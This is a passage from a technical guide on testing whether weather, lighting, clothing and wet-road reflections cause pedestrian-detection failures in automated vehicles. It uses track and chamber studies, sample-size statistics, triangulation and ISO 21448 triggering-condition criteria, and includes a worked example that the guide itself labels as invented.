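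Collecting real objects takes a lot of work, so researchers often photograph printed images instead. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes a benchmark of photographs of prints, held in place in a darkroom under different lamps. On that benchmark, choosing the exposure that made a classifier most confident, a method called Lens, worked much better than using the camera's automatic exposure.

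Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, rephotographed 20 of the benchmark's 1,000 images using two print sizes and two zoom levels. They kept the lamps and manual camera settings the same in all four setups. The table shows accuracy averaged over 12 classifier configurations.

| Setup | Automatic exposure | Lens |
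|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark, same 20 images | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide angle | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide angle | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

At wide angle, changing only the print size shifted accuracy by 32 percentage points, and Lens's advantage disappeared in all four setups. Automatic exposure also did better in a pilot with real objects, but the pilot covered only four objects under three lighting conditions. Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the published benchmark gave such different results. One possibility is that a large white page around a small print skewed the camera's light meter reading, so the print came out too dark.

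An engineer who uses prints should therefore first photograph them in good light and compare the detector's results with those on the original files. Any drop in performance from the originals to the prints comes from printing and re-photographing. Prints are also a poor substitute for a street at night, because dimming the lamp lighting the print darkens the headlights and street lamps in the picture as much as everything else.

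### Fog and rain chambers

In a chamber, the engineer can measure the fog while the sensor records. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a 30-metre-long chamber run by the research institute Cerema in Clermont-Ferrand, France. The chamber produces fog with an average droplet diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres. Its instruments record visibility and rainfall once a second, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) used the chamber to record the same scene, including dummies of a man, a woman and a child, at different fog densities.

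The short length limits which claims the engineer can test. In the fog formula given earlier, contrast depends on density times distance, so denser fog can partly make up for a shorter distance. A pedestrian 60 metres away in fog with a β of 0.03 loses as much contrast as one 25 metres away with a β of 0.072. But the nearer pedestrian appears 2.4 times as tall in the image, so the engineer would also need a smaller dummy.

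The order of tests can change a second factor. *LIBRE* (2020) reports LiDAR tests in a Japanese chamber with a 200-metre track. The researchers ran the strong-light test after the rain test, when half the track was still wet and reflective, so any difference in those recordings could come from the light or the wet road. The fog also took about ten minutes to return to full density, so a test that started too early would have used thinner fog.

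Rain is harder to control than fog. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration results from two facilities. At CARISSMA, a German test centre, an outdoor system set to 50 mm per hour delivered about 31. Cerema's system delivered about 139 mm per hour at a setting of 175, but 19 at its lowest setting of 17.

Xia and colleagues also measured rain at 45 points in part of a single lane, 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, with the system set to "drizzle". Average rainfall along the five lengthwise lines of points ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour. It fell from 11.3 to 6.4 mm per hour between two neighbouring lines about half a metre apart, so a small shift in a car's path can nearly halve the rain that falls on it.

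The artificial rain also contained too many small, slow drops. The two lines that Xia and colleagues recommend scored only 0.43 and 0.46 out of 1 for realism. Changing the nozzles can change the drops as well as the amount of water. In one LiDAR experiment Xia and colleagues review, the number of laser points on a target fell as rain increased but partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to different nozzles. The engineer should therefore measure both rainfall and drop size where the car drives, rather than rely on the setting.

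Many facilities produce only heavy rain. An indoor system at CARISSMA, described in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), starts at 16 mm per hour, which is above both official boundaries for heavy rain given earlier. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) used 64 mm per hour on a test track in Virginia. The team photographed a red car and a dummy at distances from 4 to 250 metres on a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night and a rainy night with streetlights. Comparing the two rainy nights shows the effect of streetlights in rain, but there was no dry night, so we cannot tell from these data whether rain does more harm in the dark.

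Adding rain to a scene still changes several things at once, because it puts drops on the lens, creates reflections from the road and reduces contrast. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of the drops. The researchers recorded a pedestrian in rain with and without a jet of air that cleared the camera, and calculated the share of frames in which a detector found the person over ten seconds. If the detector misses the person less often with the jet on, drops on the lens cause some of the misses, because the wet road and the rain in the air are still there. Running the jet in dry weather would show whether the jet itself affects the detector.

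### Driving the same route again

Real weather avoids the problem of artificial drops, but the engineer has to wait for it. *ACDC* (2021) contains 8,012 driving images, half of them taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. Each image in that half is matched by GPS to one of the same place in normal conditions. The real weather photographs that Ruck and colleagues used to judge edited images also come from this dataset.

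The two images in a pair show the same road and buildings but usually different traffic. Such pairs are better for testing claims about lane markings or signs than claims about pedestrians, because the people in the first image have generally left by the time the second is taken. To test a claim about pedestrians, the engineer can place a dummy at the same spot on both drives.

The camera's position also differed between the images. It was in front of the windscreen in normal conditions and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A drop in performance in rain may therefore come partly from the glass or the drops on it.

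The published results do not compare the images in each pair. The segmentation network DeepLabv3+, trained on normal city images, reached an average overlap score of 50.0% in rain and 25.0% at night. These scores come from different places, so the 25-point gap does not isolate the effect of night compared with rain. To get closer to a causal effect, an engineer can take the 1,503 pairs in which both images have labels, score the model on each image, and average the differences within pairs.

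### From crash statistics to a test track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, followed up a pattern in crash data with an experiment. According to IIHS figures reported by Streetsblog (2022), automatic emergency braking had reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by about 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads after dark, but had no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night.

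Darkness is an obvious possible cause, but speed could confound the comparison. The systems also provided no benefit on roads with speed limits above 50 mph, and unlit roads may more often have high limits.

Track tests can change the light without changing the speed. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS runs with 212 vehicles. They estimated that the average system could brake in time at up to 67 km/h by day and at night with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h with low beams. Switching the beams changes the lighting at night and little else, so this is good evidence that light matters. The analysis left out runs in which the car did not brake at all, so the true effect is larger if such failures were more common with low beams.

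Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, then tested whether road lighting or more visible clothing would help. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk. The US government recommends 20 lux.

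This factorial design gave 24 combinations, counting the dummy crossing from either side. Two more combinations tested high beams with black clothing and no road lighting. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average reduction in speed, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Clothing | Road lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
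|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
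| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |

The strips give the clearest result, because the dummy wore the same black clothes with and without them. At 20 lux without the strips, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% and the Honda by 39%. With the strips, neither car slowed at any light level. Each result with the strips probably represents about four runs, since the researchers stopped testing a combination after two consecutive runs with almost no braking.

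Clothing and light also interact. For the Mazda, 20 lux of road lighting added 54 percentage points with black clothing but subtracted 6 with white. "Dark clothing" would therefore be a poor description of the Mazda's weakness, since the car did only slightly better with white clothing than with black on the unlit road, and did much worse with white at 20 lux.

Whether the strips cause a failure also depends on the system. The Subaru stopped in time in 52 of its 53 runs.

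The smaller differences are less certain. Each percentage averages at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did not run significance tests. The Honda's speed reduction with white clothing fell from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux, but two failures to brake in six runs would be enough to cause such a drop.

An average can also hide a run in which the car barely slowed. According to IIHS's announcement, the Subaru slowed by more than 80% even in the run in which it hit the dummy. But the published averages suggest that it stopped fully in four runs and slowed by only about 10% in the fifth, since (4 × 100% + 10%) / 5 = 82%. An engineer should therefore report every run as well as the average.

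The study doesn't show why the strips stopped the cars from braking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate pieces instead of a human form. But the researchers measured only the car's movement, so the failure could also have come from sensor fusion or the braking decision. To test their explanation, an engineer could log the detector's output and compare the strips with non-reflective tape in the same pattern, or with reflective strips in other positions. The researchers also tested only one car of each model, so the results may not apply to other models or later software.

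### Four more cars

Roadworkers usually wear reflective strips on bright fabric, a combination Kidd and Spivey did not test. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring association AAA, tested a high-visibility outfit made up of a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The cars again drove at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy. At night, they used low beams and there was no street lighting. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

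| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord 2024 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry 2025 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu 2025 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 2025 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the Accord braked in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives a 17% probability of a difference at least this large by chance. With five runs per outfit, the smallest differences that are significant at the usual 5% level are four against none and five against one.

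The difference between day and night is much clearer. With high-visibility clothes, the Accord braked in all five runs by day and in none at night, a difference that would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. Such clothes evidently do not ensure that this car brakes at night, but how much they contributed to the results is unclear from the data.

### The order of the runs

AAA always tested ordinary clothes first, so anything that changed during a session could look like an effect of clothing. Its published results may show such changes. In the Malibu's five night runs with high-visibility clothes, the collision warning came earlier each time, at 10.9, 11.8, 14.7, 15.8 and 18.1 metres from the dummy. In the Tesla's daytime runs with ordinary clothes, the warning came later each time, and the last two runs ended in collisions.

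In thirteen sets, all five runs produced a warning. If run order made no difference, the probability that two or more of these sets would steadily rise or fall would be about 2%. This assumes that the tables list the runs in the order AAA drove them, and the pattern was noticed only after the fact, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove drift.

Such a drift could distort a comparison. The Malibu's warning distance grew by about 1.8 metres per run. If an engineer drives five runs with one outfit and then five with the other, a steady drift of that size would create a false difference of about 9 metres, because the second group comes five runs later on average.

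Testing the outfits in the order pale, dark, dark, pale cancels a steady drift, because both outfits have the same average position in the sequence. Drift is not always steady, so it is better to divide the session into short blocks that each contain both outfits and toss a coin for the order within each block.

Fog and rain are hard to switch on and off between runs. The engineer can compare both outfits within one filling of fog, but to measure the effect of fog itself, they have to switch between fog and clear air several times, because even twenty runs in one filling count as only one independent unit for that comparison.

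The engineer should record the time, temperature, light level at the dummy, state of the windscreen and software version for every run. AAA also set its criteria for invalid runs in advance. For example, it repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strayed more than 10 centimetres from its path. Setting such limits beforehand prevents people from discarding runs because they dislike the result.

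### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the difference the engineer wants to detect. Let d be the difference between the failure rates with and without the condition, and p the average of the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each version needs approximately:

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d² + 2 / d

| Failure rate with the reference value | Failure rate with the condition | Runs needed for each |
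|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15 |
| 20% | 60% | 29 |
| 20% | 40% | 93 |
| 6% | 21% | 95 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,843 |

With five runs per version, the test would detect a difference as large as 20% versus 80% only 38% of the time. The last row corresponds to the smallest effect that matters in the template above, 3 percentage points. Confirming such a small average effect on a track is hardly feasible, so it makes more sense to stage scenes in which editing or simulation predicts a large effect, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge.

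Measuring the distance at which the car first detects the dummy can also reduce the number of runs needed. The Camry avoided the dummy in all ten of its night runs, so counting collisions shows no difference between the outfits. Its warnings came at an average of 22.3 metres with ordinary clothes and 21.9 metres with high-visibility clothes, and varied by about 1.8 metres from run to run. With that much variation, seven runs per outfit would be enough to detect a change of 3 metres.

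Runs without any detection have no such distance, but leaving them out would remove the worst failures. The engineer can instead rank all runs by distance, put those without a detection last, and compare the ranks.

These calculations apply only to the scene on the track. Repeating runs with the same dummy in front of the same hedge makes the result for that hedge more precise but does not show what happens elsewhere. Once the effect is clear in one place, the engineer should spread the remaining runs over other backgrounds and dummies.

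## Weighing the results when the tests disagree

The four causal tests go wrong in different ways, so they sometimes give different results for the same condition. In the table, a false positive is an apparent effect when the condition has none, and a false negative is a real effect that the test does not reveal.

| Test | Cost | Rival explanations it can exclude | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
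|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching recorded cases | Low: existing data and some hand labelling | Recorded confounders, such as distance or time of day | A hidden confounder remains | A mediator is held fixed, or the slices have few comparable partners |
| Image editing | Low to medium: computing time and people to check the edits | Everything else in the photograph, recorded or not | The editor disturbs or deletes the pedestrian | The edit is too weak or lacks side effects such as sensor noise |
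| Simulation | Medium: rebuilding the scenes | Any factor the simulator can set, alone or in combination | The renderer exaggerates the condition | The renderer omits the cause |
| Physical re-capture | High: a track or chamber, staff and several minutes per run | Artefacts of edited and rendered images | Something else changes between runs, or the altered dummy no longer looks like a person | Too few runs, or a scene in which the condition hardly matters |

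The problem with altered dummies has limited one track study. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a production camera and radar on artificial cars in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, but did not vary the targets' appearance because the sensors might have stopped recognising them. The camera detected far fewer targets at night, while the radar's results barely changed. The radar is a useful control because if it had lost the targets too, something other than the light would probably have changed.

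### Which test to run next and when to stop

Matching comes first because the recordings already exist. Editing comes second because it removes the hidden confounders that matching leaves. Simulation can then separate conditions that usually occur together, such as wet roads and falling rain. Re-capture comes last and checks the scenes where the earlier tests predict a large effect. The order changes if the claim concerns drops on the lens, glare or sensor noise. Editors and simulators render these poorly, so a small re-capture straight after matching is a better use of the money.

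Each further test should be able to rule out a rival explanation that is still plausible. The engineer can stop testing when every remaining rival would lead to the same remedy and the same description of the condition. The engineer can also stop, and drop the condition, when two tests that tend to miss real effects for different reasons both put the effect clearly below the smallest one that matters (3 percentage points in the template above). One such test result is not enough, because a simulator that omits the cause will give a precise estimate of zero.

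Sometimes no affordable test can settle whether a slice names a real triggering condition. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that more evidence reduces uncertainty at increasing cost but never removes it, so someone has to set a threshold that balances cost and confidence. A condition still undecided when that threshold is reached remains a potential triggering condition.

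### Common disagreements

Two results can look contradictory when they differ only by chance. Suppose editing gives an effect of 6 points with a standard error of 1, and a track test gives 0 with a standard error of 7. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 7²), or about 7.1 points, so a gap of 6 could easily arise by chance. The track test was too small to reliably detect a 6-point effect.

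Tests may also disagree because they measured different amounts of the condition. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) compares three kinds of study on how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The effect was largest in genetic studies, smaller in studies that followed people over time, and smallest in drug trials. Known biases would have exaggerated the effect in the follow-up studies and trials, so those biases could not explain this order. Duration could explain it, because the genetic differences had lasted about 55 years on average, while the follow-up lasted 13 years and the trials less than 5. In a perception test, the equivalent of duration may be water depth or fog density, and the engineer should compare these before looking for a mistake.

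**Editing shows an effect and re-capture shows none.** If the track test was large enough and used similar scenes, the likely reason is an edit artefact. *Causal-Adapter* shows an example where whether the instruction "old" added glasses to a face depended on how another part of the prompt described the picture. To check for an artefact, the engineer can use the editor to darken the dummy's pale coat in the track photographs, then compare the detector's results on these with its results on the real photographs of the dark coat. If the detector misses the dummy only in the edited versions, the editor caused the misses.

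When matching shows no effect but editing shows one, the engineer may have matched on a mediator, such as the contrast between the pedestrian and the background, or the people affected may have had no comparable partners. Suppose the condition does nothing to the 60% of the slice with partners but adds 10 points for the other 40%. Matching then gives an effect of 0, while editing, which covers everyone, gives 4 points. To tell which explanation is right, the engineer can repeat the matching without the suspected mediator and calculate the editing effect separately for matched and unmatched people. An editing effect only among unmatched people suggests that missing partners explain the disagreement. If matching shows an effect but editing does not, the engineer should first suspect a hidden confounder, then an edit that was too weak.

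**If the suspected condition increases errors on the road but not in simulation**, the renderer probably omits an optical effect. *RainyGS* (2025), a method for adding rain to reconstructed scenes, treats wet surfaces as mirrors but calculates their reflections from the rendered image, so a headlight just outside the image cannot appear in the road. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026) replaces a common way of representing light in order to capture bright reflections better. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

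The deciding experiment is to insert the simulated pedestrian into real camera images of the road. If the misses return, the simulated road lacked the cause. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small model car and found that such mixed images reproduced real failures better than fully simulated images did. A second simulator is a weaker check because simulators' results can differ from each other as well as from reality, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies.

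**The effect appears at one site only.** This usually happens because the condition interacts with something at that site, such as the position of the lamps. A significant result at one site and a non-significant one at another are not enough to show an interaction. If the effects are 12 and 4 points, each with a standard error of 4, only the first is significant. But the difference of 8 points has a standard error of 5.7 and could easily be due to chance. If the difference is clear, the engineer should reproduce the suspected factor at the second site, for example by setting up the first site's lamps there, and test the condition with and without it.

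### An invented example: pedestrians at night on wet roads

A camera-based detector misses 18% of pedestrians at night on wet roads and 8% of all others. The engineer suspects that headlights reflected in the wet asphalt hide people's legs and outlines. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) offers some support from a related task, describing how reflections from wet roads and street lamps impair lane-marking detection.

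| Test | Comparison | Added misses, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice statistic | Wet roads at night and everything else | 10 | – |
| Matching, 600 pairs | Wet and dry roads at night, with similar street lighting, distance and occlusion | 6 | 2.0 to 10.0 |
| Editing, 1,000 night photographs | Dry road made wet, and a sham edit | 4 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| Simulation, headlight reflections off | Wet and dry roads at night | 1 | – |
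| Simulation, headlight reflections on | Wet and dry roads at night | 5 | – |
| Track, 40 runs each | Watered and dry asphalt at night, with no rain falling | 15 | about 0 to 30 |

For the paired tests, n is the number of pairs, b the number missed only with the wet road, and c the number missed only with the dry road or sham edit. The interval is:

(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

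In the editing test, b is 70 and c is 30, which gives a difference of 4.0 ± 1.9 points. In the simulation, the engineer rendered each of 2,000 wet scenes with and without headlight reflections. The detector missed 120 people only when the reflections were present and 40 only when they were absent, so the reflections raised the miss rate by 4 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 5.2.

On the track, the detector missed the dummy in 3 of 40 dry runs (7.5%) and 9 of 40 wet ones (22.5%). The difference is 15 points, and its standard error is:

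√(0.075 × 0.925 / 40 + 0.225 × 0.775 / 40) = 0.078

The 95% interval is therefore 15 ± 1.96 × 7.8, or −0.3 to 30.3 points. This calculation, the Wald method, often gives too narrow an interval for small samples. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, recalculated intervals from antibiotic trials. In 20 trials with at most 100 patients per group and success rates above 90%, the median width was 14.5 points with the Wald method and 18.1 with Newcombe's, which earlier research had found more reliable. For the track runs, Newcombe's method gives −1.0 to 30.8 points, so the choice of method makes little difference. Both intervals assume 80 independent runs, so the true uncertainty is larger if the staff watered the road only once.

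The results support headlight reflections on wet asphalt as a cause of misses. Matching and editing both show that wet roads matter at night, and in the simulation most of the effect disappears without the reflections. The track result points the same way but could be due to chance. Its 15-point effect is consistent with the 4-point effect from editing, because its interval includes 4 and the engineer staged the dummy in front of a parked car's headlights, where a large effect was likely.

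The tests do not show that night or rain is itself the triggering condition. They all compared night scenes with other night scenes, so none measured the effect of darkness. Darkness may account for some of the 4 points that matching removed, but so may distance or occlusion. Darkness is probably part of the condition, because headlight reflections are faint by day. The engineer can check this by repeating the simulation at noon. No rain was falling on the track or in the edited photographs, so the effect does not require it. Falling rain may still cause separate misses by leaving drops on the lens or reducing contrast, which could also explain why matching gives 2 points more than editing.

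Several things remain uncertain:

- The effect may be smaller than 3 points on average, since the intervals for matching, editing and simulation all extend below that limit.
- Only the simulation separated the reflections from the other effects of water, such as darker asphalt.
- The edited and simulated reflections may be too bright. A check like that of Ding and colleagues shows whether an edit stayed on the road, but not whether it has the right strength.
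- Street lamps, other kinds of asphalt and deeper water may give different results.

The engineer should first measure the brightness of the real reflections in the track photographs and compare it with the edited and simulated ones, since this is the easiest check. The next step is to repeat the wet and dry runs with the parked car's headlights switched off. If reflections are the cause, water should make little difference in these runs. Confirming a 15-point difference by counting misses would take about 100 runs per version, so the engineer should compare the distances at first detection instead.

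### Tests with a shared weakness

Four results that agree may amount to fewer than four pieces of evidence, because the tests can share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues use "triangulation" for comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated. They exclude different statistical adjustments of one dataset, because the same unrecorded confounders affect them all. Stratification, regression and matching on the same recordings therefore count as one test.

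Bloomfield and Rushby show that when two tests agree, the confidence they justify depends heavily on how far they remove the same doubts. Suppose each test alone gives an engineer 49% confidence in a claim, where the figure is a personal judgement and not an error rate. If the tests' weaknesses are independent, the probability that both fail to remove a doubt is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%, so the combined confidence is about 74%. If the second test removes only doubts that the first has already removed, confidence stays at 49%. If the two remove entirely different doubts, it reaches 98%.

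A second favourable result can lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system with two kinds of evidence: a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and a long series of tests without failures. In one numerical case, confidence was 99.96% with the tests alone and 96.7% with the proof added. The proof cast doubt on the tests because it was much more likely to succeed if the specification was wrong, and a wrong specification usually meant that the program judging the test results was wrong too. Littlewood and Wright consider some of the numbers in this case unrealistic, and in a more plausible one a second kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third.

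In the wet-road example, editing and simulation share a weakness because software draws the reflections in both. Matching uses real photographs, so agreement between matching and editing is more convincing than agreement between editing and simulation. All four tests still depend on the same detector and the same definition of a miss. If the evaluation software counts a correctly detected pedestrian as missed whenever the box includes the reflection below their feet, every test will show the same false effect.

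Agreement between tests is most convincing when their biases should push the results in opposite directions. Matching probably overstates the effect of wet asphalt, because the lens often has drops on it when real roads are wet. A simulator that omits headlights outside the picture probably understates the effect. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing approaches in advance so that they complement each other. For an error slice, this means writing down each test's main weakness, and which way it should bias the result, before running the test.

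### Fixing the decision rule before the results

The track result shows why engineers should choose the rule before testing. The wet-road claim is undecided if the rule requires the track interval to lie above zero, but supported if the track only has to agree in direction. Both rules are reasonable, so anyone who has seen the results can pick the one that gives the answer they prefer. They can do the same with the statistical method. With one more miss on the wet road, Newcombe's interval would lie just above zero, but Fisher's exact test would still give a 6.6% probability of a difference at least this large by chance.

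A rule for the example could look like this:

| Verdict | Required results |
|---|---|
| Supported | Intervals above zero in two tests without a shared main weakness, a track difference in the same direction, and at least half of the effect gone in a test with the reflections switched off |
| Not supported | Intervals entirely below 3 points in two tests with different typical false negatives |
| Undecided at this budget | Anything else |

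The invented results meet the first requirement. The last of the three verdicts needs to be available from the start, because otherwise people will force an unclear result into one of the other two. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an attempt to reproduce a robotics model, gave one comparison the verdict "cannot be settled at this budget". Its decision rules were saved in timestamped version control before the data existed. Another of its results did not generalise.

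The rule should also fix the number of runs. An engineer who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps that chance below 5%. Without such a plan, the engineer cannot add more runs to the 80 from the track and still test them all at the 5% level.

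*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports that researchers struggled to specify their analyses in advance. When they can't specify a choice, they can sometimes specify how they will make it. For example, an engineer who does not yet know which attributes to match on can commit to choosing them by applying the back-door criterion to the causal graph.

Departures from the plan are acceptable if the engineer reports them. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways for language models to retrieve information, one run started 77 minutes before the plan was registered, which broke the researchers' own rule. They disclosed this and acknowledged that it weakened their claim to have decided in advance. But the first scores were produced 44 minutes after registration, so nobody could have adjusted the registered thresholds to fit them. An assessor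 can check an error slice the same way, by comparing the dates of the decision rule and the first detector results.

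## Deciding whether the condition is specific enough to record

Once the tests support a cause, the engineer has to word it for the safety analysis. "Dark clothing" and "a dark coat in front of a hedge on an unlit street" can describe the same misses. The wording affects which scenes other teams test, which remedy they choose, and how often they expect a vehicle to encounter the condition.

### What the standards ask for

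Clause 7 of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers identifying and evaluating potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions, including those related to planning algorithms, sensors, actuators and foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then assesses whether the system's response to the triggering conditions is acceptable. This requires estimating how likely the resulting hazards are, so someone must be able to count how often each condition occurs. Clause 8 lists possible measures for when the risk is too high, including modifying the system, restricting the function and handing control to the driver. Restricting the function is possible only if the vehicle or its driver can recognise the condition.

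The definition requires a "specific condition" but gives no measure of how specific it must be. Its notes allow for several conditions that develop gradually. According to a note on misuse, a driver's misuse may be only part of a triggering condition if the hazardous behaviour also depends on other conditions in the scenario.

Published examples vary widely in breadth. Some are as broad as Neurohr's "rain" and "night". *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) lists a pedestrian whose legs are hidden by traffic barrels and whose clothes are a similar colour to them.

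A new edition may settle the matter, but not soon. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is still the published edition. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's listing of the working draft has the same scope statement as the 2022 edition. A record should name the edition whose terms it uses.

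According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also requires developers to identify cases in which an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. Developers must report these cases to the team developing the surrounding system. An example is a detector that meets its miss-rate requirement except for dark coats against dark backgrounds.

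This duty depends on where the detector falls short, not on why, so an engineer can report a real error slice as a limit of the detector before the cause is known and add the triggering condition later. Patel and Jung also point out that ISO 21448's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others. Even if the detector performs well on average over the whole operational design domain, the engineer therefore still needs to report any part where it performs poorly.

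### Five criteria for an entry

An engineer cannot tell from the definition or the reporting duty when to stop refining a description. The criteria below are a proposal, and each is followed by an example that fails it.

| Criterion | Example that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The effect survives intervention | "Low luminance" in the weather example | Most of the observed gap disappears when only the light changes |
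| No narrower description explains the effect | "Dark coat" in the simulated scenes | The coat adds 13 percentage points of misses against a dark hedge but only 1 against a pale wall |
| No broader description covers the same failures | "Dark coat against a hedge" | Dark doorways and dark vans may have the same effect as hedges |
| Other people can recognise or reproduce the condition | "Heavy rain" | Official boundaries differ, so two teams may label the same shower differently |
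| The condition leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | A billboard showing a person, in a test by Xing and colleagues | The vehicle behaved in an unintended way but created no hazard |

A description that is too broad can hide a serious effect. A dark coat adds 13 points when the pedestrian stands in front of something dark and 1 point otherwise. If only 10% of pedestrians stand in front of something dark, the average effect is 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.2 points. That is below the 3-point limit in the template for causal claims, so the engineer would drop the condition despite its large effect against dark backgrounds.

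A description that is too narrow can make a serious risk look acceptable. Suppose a condition causes ten dangerous failures to brake per million hours, and the limit for each entry is two. If the engineer splits the condition into ten equally common kinds of dark background, each entry has one failure per million hours and passes. Entries with the same cause and remedy therefore need a combined risk estimate, even if the engineer keeps them separate for testing.

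To check whether others can recognise a condition, the engineer can give its written description to two people who have not seen the detector's results and ask both to label the same sample of scenes. If they often disagree, the description needs a measured boundary, such as the share of light the coat reflects. A colleague should also be able to stage the condition from the description alone.

### Narrowing and widening

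To narrow a description, the engineer divides the scenes by one more attribute, measures the effect in each group and drops the groups where it disappears. In the simulated scenes, dividing by background narrows "dark coat" to "dark coat against a dark hedge". As with two test sites, the engineer should base the decision to narrow on the difference between the two effects and the confidence interval for that difference.

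Narrowing the condition carries the same risk of chance findings as searching for slices, so it is safer to choose attributes from the causal graph and measure the final effect again on new scenes. Each split also leaves fewer independent units in each group. The engineer can stop when the remaining groups no longer differ clearly, or when another split would not change the remedy, the test scenes or the estimated risk.

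To widen a description, the engineer removes one attribute and tests the scenes that this adds. Averaging the new scenes with the old ones can hide a weak effect in the new ones. If 400 old scenes have an effect of 13 points and 100 new ones have an effect of 1, the average is still 10.6. The attribute then seems unnecessary, even though the effect almost disappears in the new scenes, which lack it.

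In a hypothetical continuation of the coat example, the engineer starts with the condition "an adult in a dark coat in front of a hedge, on an unlit street, more than 20 metres away".

| Attribute removed | Newly admitted scenes | Effect in those scenes, in points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Dark doorways and dark parked vans | 12 (8 to 16) | Replace with "dark background" |
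| Adult | Children | 14 (9 to 19) | Remove |
| Unlit street | Streets with working lamps | 0 (−2 to 2) | Keep |
| More than 20 metres away | Nearer pedestrians | 4 (0 to 8) | Keep for now and test more near pedestrians |

Widening the description further, to "low contrast between pedestrian and background", would make it too broad, at least if "contrast" refers only to how similar the coat and background are. It would then also include pale coats against pale walls, but the detector missed only 5% of those pedestrians, the lowest rate of the four combinations. The detector may still respond to contrast in some other form, since a pedestrian in a pale coat may have dark trousers or cast a visible shadow on the wall.

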